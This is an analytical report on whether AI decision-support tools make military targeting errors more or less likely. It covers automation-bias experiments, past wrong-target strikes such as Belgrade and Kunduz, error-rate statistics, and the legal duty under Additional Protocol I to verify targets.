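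When the robot disagreed, the 135 students in the first experiment changed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and the 423 online volunteers in the second did so in 67.3 percent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on their first answers to 53.8 percent after a disagreement, and the volunteers' fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. A humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that gave advice in a text box.

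Deferring to the robot may have been somewhat reasonable, since the participants had only their memory to go on. The students who changed their answers had also been less confident in them, rating their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers. Participants were also unlikely to notice that the robot was guessing. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with a guessing robot in about six of 12 trials, and with a robot that is right 90 percent of the time in about eight. Targeting staff face a similar difficulty if nobody tells them which of their past approvals were wrong.

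Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. That caution may do little to protect a building with an outdated label, because the building is already listed as "military" when the reviewer first sees it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. The researchers then gave them advice, right or wrong at random, and said it came from either an AI or a human analyst. Participants switched their answer in 23 percent of rounds with advice. Among people advised by the AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz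 and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The curve is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Switching was not necessarily an error, since the advice was often right. In the practice rounds, participants identified only 53 percent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to accept help. The top of the curve is also probably based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

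### Cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases and civilians in 18.2 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets also followed a well-tested adviser almost twice as often as one still in testing, while the civilians followed both at nearly the same rate.

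The researchers think West Point's training is a likely reason for the cadets' result, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians and had identified 77 percent of the aircraft during practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Background in AI made no significant difference after the researchers adjusted for the other factors, which counts against the idea that courses on AI explain the cadets' result. General military training, or the kind of person who gets into West Point, could also explain it.

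The same study reports that cadets and civilians alike rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. The figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include everyone who kept their answer when the advice was right, even if that answer already matched the advice. The number of trials supports this reading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it must include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

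In an Australian experiment, neither correct nor wrong AI-style labels significantly changed how often officer cadets made the right decision about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets act as gunners protecting a patrol. In each of 12 short clips, a stranger appeared, for example with a rifle or a camera, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels, and some of those labels were wrong. The cadets also made many mistakes that the labels did not cause. In one set of clips, they were far more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. An experiment of this size could miss a moderate effect, and the cadets knew that the labels might be wrong.

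The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system. Its sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming it without evidence.

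That criticism is fair, but as Shereshevsky describes it, the experiment measured how willing people were to approve a strike, which is little evidence of whether they could tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. A reviewer who rejected a random third of recommendations would look averse to algorithms and still approve about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Similarly, if more detail leads people to approve the software's recommendations more often, that is an improvement only when the recommendations are right.

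People also cannot distrust software if they do not know it was involved. According to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. At Minab, the military label reportedly came from the official database, so an officer who trusted analysts and distrusted algorithms would have had reason to accept it.

Surveys of more senior officers add little on this point because they measured attitudes, and an officer who favours strict oversight can still approve a name after 20 seconds. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) found that trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges depended on technical features, the kind of operation and the degree of oversight. An earlier survey, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, had nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample.

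### Patriot and Aegis

Accidents show that whether a reviewer catches a wrong recommendation depends heavily on the organisation around them. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems with very similar functions. Both can leave identification to the crew, recommend targets for the crew to engage, or fire without further human action. A 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compares how the two services used them.

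The Army favoured automation in its Patriot missile system, which had gained a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. Critics later faulted the Army's training for relying on "rote drills". In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units took part in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in automatic mode, and a soldier confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. One researcher described a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff as "de facto a fully automated system".

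The Navy relied more on its sailors than on the machine. Several sailors work on identifying each aircraft, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and a training manual warned that the identification equipment might malfunction. But in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Trusting Aegis would have saved the passengers, because it had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack, reported a descending military aircraft.

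A few accidents in two services can't show how often either approach fails. Air-defence crews also have seconds to judge a moving object, while the Minab school had stood in the same place for years. But the comparison does show that defaults and drills can determine how closely people look before any individual bias comes in. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to senior people when those people set procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The reported decision to let Israeli officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence would be an example, because an officer who followed it was obeying a rule, whatever he thought of the software.

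### Would targeting staff do better?

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students; 423 online volunteers | Only from memory | Changed their answer in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults | Yes in easier rounds, only partly in harder ones | Switched in 23% of rounds with advice, right or wrong |
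| Kahn and colleagues (West Point) | 236 cadets; 702 civilians | Yes; the analysis of errors left out the harder rounds | Switched to wrong AI advice in 8% and 18% of cases |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 officer cadets | Yes, by watching the person | Labels had no significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Some received more detailed information | Approved fewer strikes when the source was software |

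The military participants deferred less than the volunteers. Their training may have made them harder to mislead, but the cadets could also look at the wing or the rifle, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a picture they had seen for less than a second. The warning the Australian cadets received is unlikely to explain the difference, because Holbrook's robot gave a similar one.

An outdated entry in a target list is often hard to check from the reviewer's desk, like the harder aircraft rounds, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. The West Point researchers left those rounds out of their analysis of errors because nobody could verify the answer. Their result therefore shows that cadets are fairly good at rejecting advice that conflicts with what they can see, but not how they would treat a folder in which every document has the same outdated label.

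Real targeting may also encourage more trust than the experiments did. The machine was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and robot tasks, while perhaps a few percent of the entries on a target list are wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. The Israeli officer B. similarly said that officers dropped their more thorough checks once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. Participants in both tasks also had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer of a target list normally sees the recommendation first and may never form a separate opinion.

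Other differences favour the professionals, who work in teams, can ask for new images and often have days to consider a fixed target. They also know that the people in the building are real. The Israeli results suggest that high stakes make soldiers more cautious about software recommendations, at least when they know the source. It is hard to say which of these influences is stronger. There appears to be no published experiment in which working target analysts reviewed complete folders that contained a few outdated entries.

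There is even less evidence on how often officers make errors of omission, such as failing to notice that a clinic is missing from the no-strike list. The West Point experiment could not test for these errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

### Prompts, explanations and confidence figures

Designers have tried to make people more critical of a machine's advice. Most of these attempts either make users weigh the evidence themselves or show them how certain the model is, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

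Methods in the first group, called cognitive forcing, include making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only if they ask. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such methods reduced overtrust. The effect seems to depend heavily on the details of the method. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, people judged the AI's work most accurately when given "what if" prompts. When given prompts about the AI's assumptions, they did worse than with no prompts.

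Explanations and confidence figures can backfire. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared unaided raters with raters who had an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, showing its judgement with its evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct answer by slightly more than half. Adding a confidence figure barely helped. When raters saw material from the assistant without its judgement, the harm was smaller and not statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the Israeli finding that more information led to more thoughtful evaluations. Both findings could hold if detail makes any recommendation more persuasive, which is useful when the recommendation is right and dangerous when it is wrong.

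Language models may add to the problem because they write fluently. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on about 65 percent of the answers that a model worded confidently. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether written analysis from a language model would help people decide when to follow an AI's advice as they predicted someone's income or risk of reoffending. The analysis made no significant difference to how often they followed wrong predictions or rejected right ones. Neither study involved targeting, but a fluent summary of intelligence documents could also hide an analyst's doubts.

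### Three reasons a review fails

According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, much of the debate about checking AI-recommended targets has concentrated on operators, particularly how long they have to decide, what they know and what biases they have. A reviewer may approve a wrong target because they trust the recommendation too much, have too little time or lack contrary information, and these causes have different remedies.

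A reviewer who trusts the system too much discounts evidence against its recommendation. In the British Post Office scandal, for example, a faulty accounting system made it look as if money was missing from local branches, and 736 people who ran them were wrongfully prosecuted despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. At Minab, the evidence for overtrust is the claim by Bloomberg's unnamed sources that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven. Commanders also reportedly bypassed the software's alerts about old data, but that points to haste rather than overtrust, since the alerts were right.

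A reviewer with too little time may have to move on before finding a problem they would otherwise have caught. The experiments provide little evidence about this. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked to answer and still deferred to the robot, so people can defer to a machine without time pressure, though time pressure could well make them do so more often. There is also some dispute about how rushed the Israeli reviews were. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting by The Washington Post and say that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, but B. was describing his own work.

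The remaining cause is the least visible, because the reviewer may do everything right and still miss the error. If the folder, the database and the no-strike list are all wrong in the same way, even a sceptical officer with plenty of time will still approve the strike. At Minab, target developers reportedly never saw the analyst's 2019 remark, and in Gaza the voice check could not show that someone was a rescue worker.

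An investigator could repeat the review to find out why officers approved a wrong target. If the same officers reject the target after an extra hour with the same folder, the problem was time. If they reject it only after someone adds a recent photograph, they lacked information. If the photograph was in the folder all along and they had looked at it, they probably trusted the target's label too much.

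### What more training could fix

Training addresses overtrust more directly than it does the other two causes. How much it would help depends on how common those two are, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 entries on a list are wrong, and reviewers can get at contrary evidence for eight of them but have time to open it for only four. After seeing it, they still defer to the software either 18 percent of the time, as the young civilians did with wrong advice in the aircraft task, or 60 percent of the time, roughly as Holbrook's volunteers did.

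| Change | Errors caught if reviewers defer 18% of the time | Errors caught if they defer 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Training lowers deference to 8%, the cadets' rate | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Time to open all the available evidence | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Contrary evidence within reach for all 20 errors | 8.2 | 4.0 |

If the reviewers are already fairly sceptical, training adds less than half an error to the total they catch, while more time doubles that total. If they defer as readily as Holbrook's volunteers, training helps about as much as the other changes. The military experiments suggest that targeting staff are closer to the sceptical reviewers, though this is uncertain for the reasons given above. Even the best-trained reviewers in the example miss 16 of the 20 errors if training is the only change.

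Training cannot give reviewers more time or connect a tool to a database it has no link to. It can help somewhat with missing information by teaching reviewers to look beyond the folder, for example for a website like the Minab school's. This would probably be more useful than a general warning about AI, since the robot in Holbrook's experiment gave that warning itself and most people still followed the robot. It would also avoid teaching crews to distrust the machine when it is right, as it was on the Vincennes. But analysts can do this only if their commanders give them time to search and are willing to delay a strike over what they find.

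## Did target lists fail in the same way before AI?

Long before software recommended targets, US forces struck places that their records described wrongly or incompletely. The closest parallel to Minab is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo. Three other strikes, in Baghdad, Kunduz and Kabul, went wrong for different reasons.

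### Belgrade: an embassy at its old address

The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. The CIA had its street address but needed coordinates. The agency's director later told Congress that an officer consulted three maps, none of which showed the building, and then estimated its position with a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate result (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). The estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

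Staff then checked whether any protected buildings stood near those coordinates. The search found nothing, because every database that listed the embassy still placed it about four miles away, at the address it had left in 1996. US officials had visited the new building and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered that address in the databases. The Belgrade strike required two separate mistakes, whereas at Minab one missed change may have made both the target list and the no-strike list wrong.

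Officials reviewed the target at three CIA meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located it, and the estimate "took on the mantle of fact". The target package contained no warning, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed that the location was accurate. They checked the coordinates against what a mapping analyst had entered in the database for the same target, a method that Tenet called circular.

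One intelligence officer did doubt the location, though he never suspected that the building was an embassy. He had learned of the target by chance and remembered that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found supporting information, but he left for training before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he found the building on that night's list. He called Naples again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. Staff there said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target. The bombs killed three people.

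Like the analyst who reportedly noticed changes at Minab in 2019, this officer knew something important about a target that was not his responsibility. Tenet described no procedure that would have delayed the strike while someone investigated the officer's doubt.

Tenet also said that database maintenance was often the first work cut when resources were tight, and that staff saw it as unrewarding. He promised faster updates for critical entries and a report whenever a foreign embassy moved. In a later annual report, quoted in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000), he called the bombing a "painful wake-up call" about keeping databases current. But the embassy rule covered only one kind of protected building, and twenty years later GAO found that the main US database still depended heavily on manual updates.

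### Baghdad: a bunker with families inside

On 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, US aircraft bombed a fortified building in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. Iraq told the UN that 204 people had died. The director of the city's forensic institute counted 310, including about 130 children, and later counts exceed 400.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, which Just Security republished in 2022, defended the strike. The department said Iraq had built an air-raid shelter there in the 1980s and later converted it into a military command bunker, with guards, barbed wire and camouflage. It also said Iraq had let civilians, apparently the families of officers who worked there, sleep on the level above the command centre without the US-led coalition knowing.

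Unlike the Minab entry, this label was based on recent intelligence. Military briefers quoted in Human Rights Watch's *The Means and Methods of Attack* said they had added the building to the target list after two or three weeks of activity, including intercepted communications and visits by military vehicles. But a US general acknowledged that it had been an air-raid shelter in 1985, which was a reason to check whether civilians still used it.

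A father whose wife and five children died in the shelter told Human Rights Watch that he used to take them there at about five in the afternoon and that they came home at about seven in the morning. A US general suggested that reconnaissance had missed civilians because they arrived after dark. Human Rights Watch asked why nobody had seen them leaving in daylight.

The building's military use is still disputed. The father said he had never noticed any, and a journalist who went there after the attack saw no barbed wire or camouflage. Other accounts say it was a shelter for officials that opened to local families about two weeks before the bombing. The department was defending its own decision, and the father knew only what he had seen on his visits.

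If the department was right, the building was both a command post and a shelter, and a single label such as "command bunker" left out the second use. Evidence that soldiers use a building does not rule out civilians being there too, so analysts would have had to look for the families separately, at the hours when they came and went.

### Kunduz: a correct entry that the crew did not have

The no-strike entry for the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was correct. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given the hospital's coordinates to several US officials, and staff had entered them properly in the no-strike database, according to US Central Command's (CENTCOM's) *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

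On 3 October 2015, the crew of an AC-130 gunship attacked the hospital without that database on board. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reports that the aircraft had taken off more than an hour early to support troops on the ground, before anyone had loaded the database. Someone emailed the data to the aircraft during the flight but did not check that it had arrived. *16 blamed for mistakes in deadly U.S. attack on Afghan clinic* (Burns, 2016) reports that it had not.

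The crew was looking for a building held by insurgents about 400 metres from the hospital, and the hospital roughly matched its description. The people who called in and authorised the attack had never seen either building. The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began alerting US officials at about 2:19, but the warning had to pass through several levels of command, and the firing did not stop until about 2:38. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later raised the number to 42.

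CENTCOM (2016) reported that after the attack, the military began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft in advance. This addresses what went wrong at Kunduz, but it would not help with a school or clinic that is missing from the database, or one that staff added after the crew's copy was made.

### Kabul: eight hours of observation

A US strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The strike did not depend on an old record. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and US forces expected another. Intelligence suggested that the attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla. Ahmadi drove one, and US forces followed him for eight hours before the strike.

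Analysts saw Ahmadi put a package "carefully" into the boot, according to documents described in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. They judged from its size and his careful handling that it contained explosives. But careful handling is evidence of a bomb only if bombers load cars more carefully than other people. An aid worker loading something heavy or fragile might do the same.

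The Air Force's inspector general interviewed 22 people directly involved. The public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief). The inspector general found no violation of the law and stressed how serious the threat had seemed. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot see which observations should have made the analysts reconsider. The Intercept (2021) concluded that the evidence behind fatal strikes is "often razor thin".

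Kabul was not an isolated case. The New York Times visited more than 100 sites of civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan and found confirmation bias among many strike planners, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. More surveillance may not correct this bias, because it also gives planners more ambiguous behaviour to misread.

### The case that AI reduces errors

The Minab school even appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters report that Semafor cites. A program could search such sources and compare satellite images for every entry on a list, including those that nobody doubts.

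Tenet said nobody preparing the target could reasonably have been expected to ask where the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was. A program that routinely searched intelligence reports for protected sites near each target might have found the 1997 report without anyone having to ask. Computer vision would probably have been less useful, because satellite images of the embassy showed no flags, seals or clear markings.

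AI could also bring a more general benefit by improving information about civilians. Targeting relies mainly on intelligence about threats, so information about civilians is often wrong or missing, according to CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023). CNA, a US research organisation that works for the military, found such problems in most of the incidents of civilian harm it analysed. Its *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* draws on several thousand incidents to identify the causes of harm, and then the tasks where AI might help. Software can easily gather scattered information about schools, clinics and aid workers, which analysts rarely have time to do.

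CNA also suggests software that recognises protective symbols when people miss them, for instance because infrared sensors show colours poorly. Such software would probably not have saved the Kunduz hospital, where investigators found no internationally recognised symbol that the crew could readily see at night. A reliable connection to the existing no-strike list would have been enough to save it.

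Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that she also sees potential for AI to improve militaries' record on civilian casualties (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). She added that people should remain accountable.

Software can also free analysts from collecting data, which Maven's founder estimated used to take nearly all their time. Halving that work would leave about half their time for analysis, though commanders might demand more targets instead.

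Most of this describes what the military could do with AI. Semafor reported that the military's current AI is mostly meant for identifying unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab school was a fixed site already on a list. In Kabul, a model given the same video and the same warning about a white Corolla might have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

### The case that AI raises the harm

AI could lower the share of wrong targets and still increase their number. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, according to a White House count cited by Klare. NATO struck just over 900 in Yugoslavia over 78 days in 1999. Those are averages of about 340 and 12 targets a day. Software does not explain the whole difference, since the campaigns had different aims and forces, and targets may have been counted differently.

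The US deputy defence secretary told Congress that staff had misidentified only one of those 900 targets, the embassy, during target development (Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). At the same rate, 13,000 targets would include about 14 such errors. AI would have to cut the error rate by a factor of about 14 to bring that down to one.

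A military might have struck all the same sites without AI, only more slowly. In that case, speed by itself would not add wrong targets, but it would leave less time for someone to notice an error, or for the war to end, before a wrong target was struck. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target found support for his view three days before the bombing. With one more day, he might have reached someone who could stop it.

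Reviewers would also have less time for each target. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that automation bias could turn approval into "a mere formality". The software can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes, so reviewers may have little time between lists.

AI can also make an old entry look freshly checked. In Belgrade, reviewers trusted the coordinates partly because the package did not include their source. In Maven, an old database entry may appear beside current drone video and a priority ranking, so a user could easily assume that someone has checked it recently. But software can also make an entry's age more obvious, as it did before the Minab strike, when commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts.

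Semafor's reporter compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he argues have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. But he also warns that automation could make deadly mistakes at scale. Researchers can test the claim about cars by comparing crashes with distance driven. Governments sometimes publish the number of air strike targets, but hardly ever the number that were wrong.

### What figures would settle it?

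Hamre's testimony is a rare exception. He told Congress about 30 cases in which NATO had caused damage it did not intend. In ten of them it had hit the right target but also killed civilians. Two were due to mechanical failure, three to people identifying the wrong target, and one was the embassy. The other 14 were still unexplained. The error rate therefore depends on which cases count as wrong targets:

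| Cases counted as wrong targets | Number | Per 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified during target development | 1 | 1.1 |
| The above, plus three other human errors of identification | 4 | 4.4 |
| The above, plus all 14 unexplained cases | 18 | 20 |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, because mechanical failures may explain some of the 14. All three figures could also be too low. If NATO bombed an empty warehouse that its records listed as a barracks, the mistake might have gone unreported.

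No comparable count for the Iran war appears to be public. The White House said in April that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, although The New York Times had already reported the investigators' preliminary findings on the school. Nobody has published a review of the other targets, so an error rate based on Minab alone would not be evidence that AI made targeting safer. That rate would be 0.08 per thousand, about one-fourteenth of the lowest rate for Kosovo.

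The only reported accuracy figure for Gaza is Unit 8200's estimate that 90 percent of Lavender's identifications in a sample were correct. The estimate covers names on a list, not completed strikes, and there is no published figure for the names that Israeli analysts picked by hand before the war.

Older statistics do not give a baseline either. CNA (2018) attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. But that is a share of casualties, not of targets, and it includes cases such as a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. During the Gulf War, spokesmen cited an 80 percent "success rate" for air missions. According to press reports collected by Human Rights Watch, this measured how often aircraft released their bombs over what pilots believed was the target, not how often the bombs hit it.

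Total civilian deaths would be a poor measure of errors in target lists. *Mistakes in War* (2024) distinguishes misidentified targets from undetected civilians, secondary explosions and people who enter the area after the weapon is released. A more accurate list would not protect people who enter the area late, and a smaller bomb could save lives even if the list became less accurate.

A useful comparison would start with random samples of targets struck before and after a force adopted the software. Independent reviewers would check what each place or person was, using evidence that the original planners did not have, and count every wrong label, including those that led to no deaths. They would also need to know how many wrong entries staff had removed before the strikes, to tell whether a lower error rate came from better records or more careful review.

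The samples might have to be very large. Reviewers would need about 23,000 targets from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from one wrong target per thousand to two, at the usual 5 percent significance level. US forces had struck fewer than 23,000 targets in Iran by early April. If the rate rose from 20 per thousand to 40, reviewers would need about 1,100 targets from each period.

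Comparing targets that Maven recommended with other targets from the same war would avoid some of the differences between wars. Reviewers would still have to allow for the fact that staff may have used Maven for easier or harder targets. They would also need records of which targets Maven recommended, and the US military may not have kept them.

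## What does the law require of those who approve a listed target?

International law requires the people who plan and approve an attack to look for errors in the target list, but it does not require the list to be free of them. It also sets out how they must treat a person or building whose status is in doubt.

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Orenstein stresses that last phrase in *When Intelligence Fails* (Just Security, March 2026) because it makes the building's current status decisive. In the invented harbour compound, the barracks that became a clinic stopped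 being a lawful target once the navy had moved out, even though the database still listed it as a barracks.

Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians throughout their military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Natali Gbele's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) explains that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the time, information and technical means available.

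The Protocol does not bind the United States, Israel or Iran as a treaty. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding, applies to them anyway. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026), the duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend a mistaken attack are both customary and applied in the Iran war. The United States accepts the general rule on precautions as custom, writes Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

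States that accept the same rule disagree about how demanding it is. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, notes that Australia, Côte d'Ivoire, France and the Netherlands have read it as requiring accurate intelligence before an attack, including on where protected places are and how local civilians live. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual requires people to distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets in good faith, using the information they have at the time. It adds that poor military judgement, such as a mistake that kills civilians, does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions. An officer who relies on an outdated target folder is therefore in a better legal position under the US reading than under the other, at least if nothing suggested that the folder was out of date.

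### The benefit of the doubt

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether the person is one. Article 52 sets a similar rule for places normally used for civilian purposes, such as schools, homes and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether such a place is being used to help the enemy's military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

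The United States long denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, and earlier editions of its Law of War Manual took that position. The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023, and it now describes a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Kumar still treated this text as current in April 2026. The manual also lists a civilian school among the objects that forces may not attack unless information "evaluated in good faith" indicates that it is a military objective.

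Neither version of the presumption would necessarily have protected the school in Minab. An officer can give a school the benefit of the doubt only if they know that it is a school or that its record may be wrong. The entry that reached US Central Command reportedly described a Revolutionary Guard facility, which is not a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Under the manual's wording, that label might count as available information that the building was military. An earlier error can therefore remove the doubt that the presumption depends on, so civilians must rely mostly on the duty to verify for protection.

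With Lavender the doubt was easier to see, because the system reportedly gave each person a score. By that measure, someone just above the threshold was less likely to be a militant than someone near the top of the scale. The Protocol does not state how much doubt is enough. When ratifying it, the United Kingdom declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them. Even on this more permissive reading, someone has to make that assessment, and checking only that the name on the list belongs to a man is a very small part of it. If analysts verified each target independently, as the Israeli military says its rules required, the main objection would be to the quality of their evidence.

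The label on a list may also differ from the legal category. The Lavender team, for example, reportedly counted employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Civil servants who take no part in the fighting are generally civilians, and the Protocol gives civil defence workers special protection. An officer who verifies such a target has to ask whether the person is a fighter or is taking a direct part in hostilities, not just whether the person meets the army's definition of an operative.

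### When may a commander rely on a list?

In attacks from a distance, commanders normally depend on intelligence services and reconnaissance. The law does not require them to inspect every site in person, which would be impossible with a thousand sites. They are still responsible for assessing how reliable the information is, as Gbele notes, citing the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol.

According to a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, and must have their forces use the available technical means to identify them. The committee gave commanders some discretion over how to use their resources, and said that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of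 cases. It advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible for the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. But that advice concerned criminal responsibility, and the standard for a breach of Article 57 is lower.

The remark about percentages is hard to apply to very long lists. A commander who approves 1,000 targets, of which 2 percent are wrong, may see nothing to doubt in any single entry and have 98 percent confidence in it, yet still expect to hit 20 wrong places. Article 57 sets no acceptable error rate but requires feasible checks, so the question is whether a feasible check would have found many of the 20.

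At half an hour per entry, 20 analysts could check the whole list in 25 working hours. It is hard to argue that this is infeasible for fixed sites that planners have been preparing to strike for months. A half-hour check is not feasible for a mobile missile launcher that may leave in ten minutes. The same commander could therefore be entitled to rely on a recent but thinly sourced report about the launcher, but not on a well-organized ten-year-old file about a building.

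Orenstein applies the feasibility standard in much this way. The Minab site was a fixed installation, US forces could observe it, and commercial satellite images showed that its use had changed. Using data that was years out of date in those circumstances is "difficult to reconcile" with doing everything feasible. Gbele adds an argument from the legal scholar Marko Milanovic that journalists had identified the school from open sources, which suggests that military staff could have too. This is persuasive, but the journalists knew after the strike which building to look at. Before the strike, analysts would have had to check every comparable entry on the list, so feasibility should be judged by the work needed to check them all.

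What is feasible also depends on rank. Kumar quotes commentators who point out that a very senior commander may be able to take measures well beyond a junior commander's authority. The officer who enters coordinates cannot hire analysts or postpone a campaign, but can open the latest image and report a doubt. The head of a regional command can require recent imagery for every fixed target, delay strikes on sites that nobody has rechecked, and ask for more staff. Relying on a list may therefore be reasonable for a junior officer but unreasonable for the general who decided how staff should maintain and use it. Kumar thinks any reasonable commander would require updated imagery at regular intervals.

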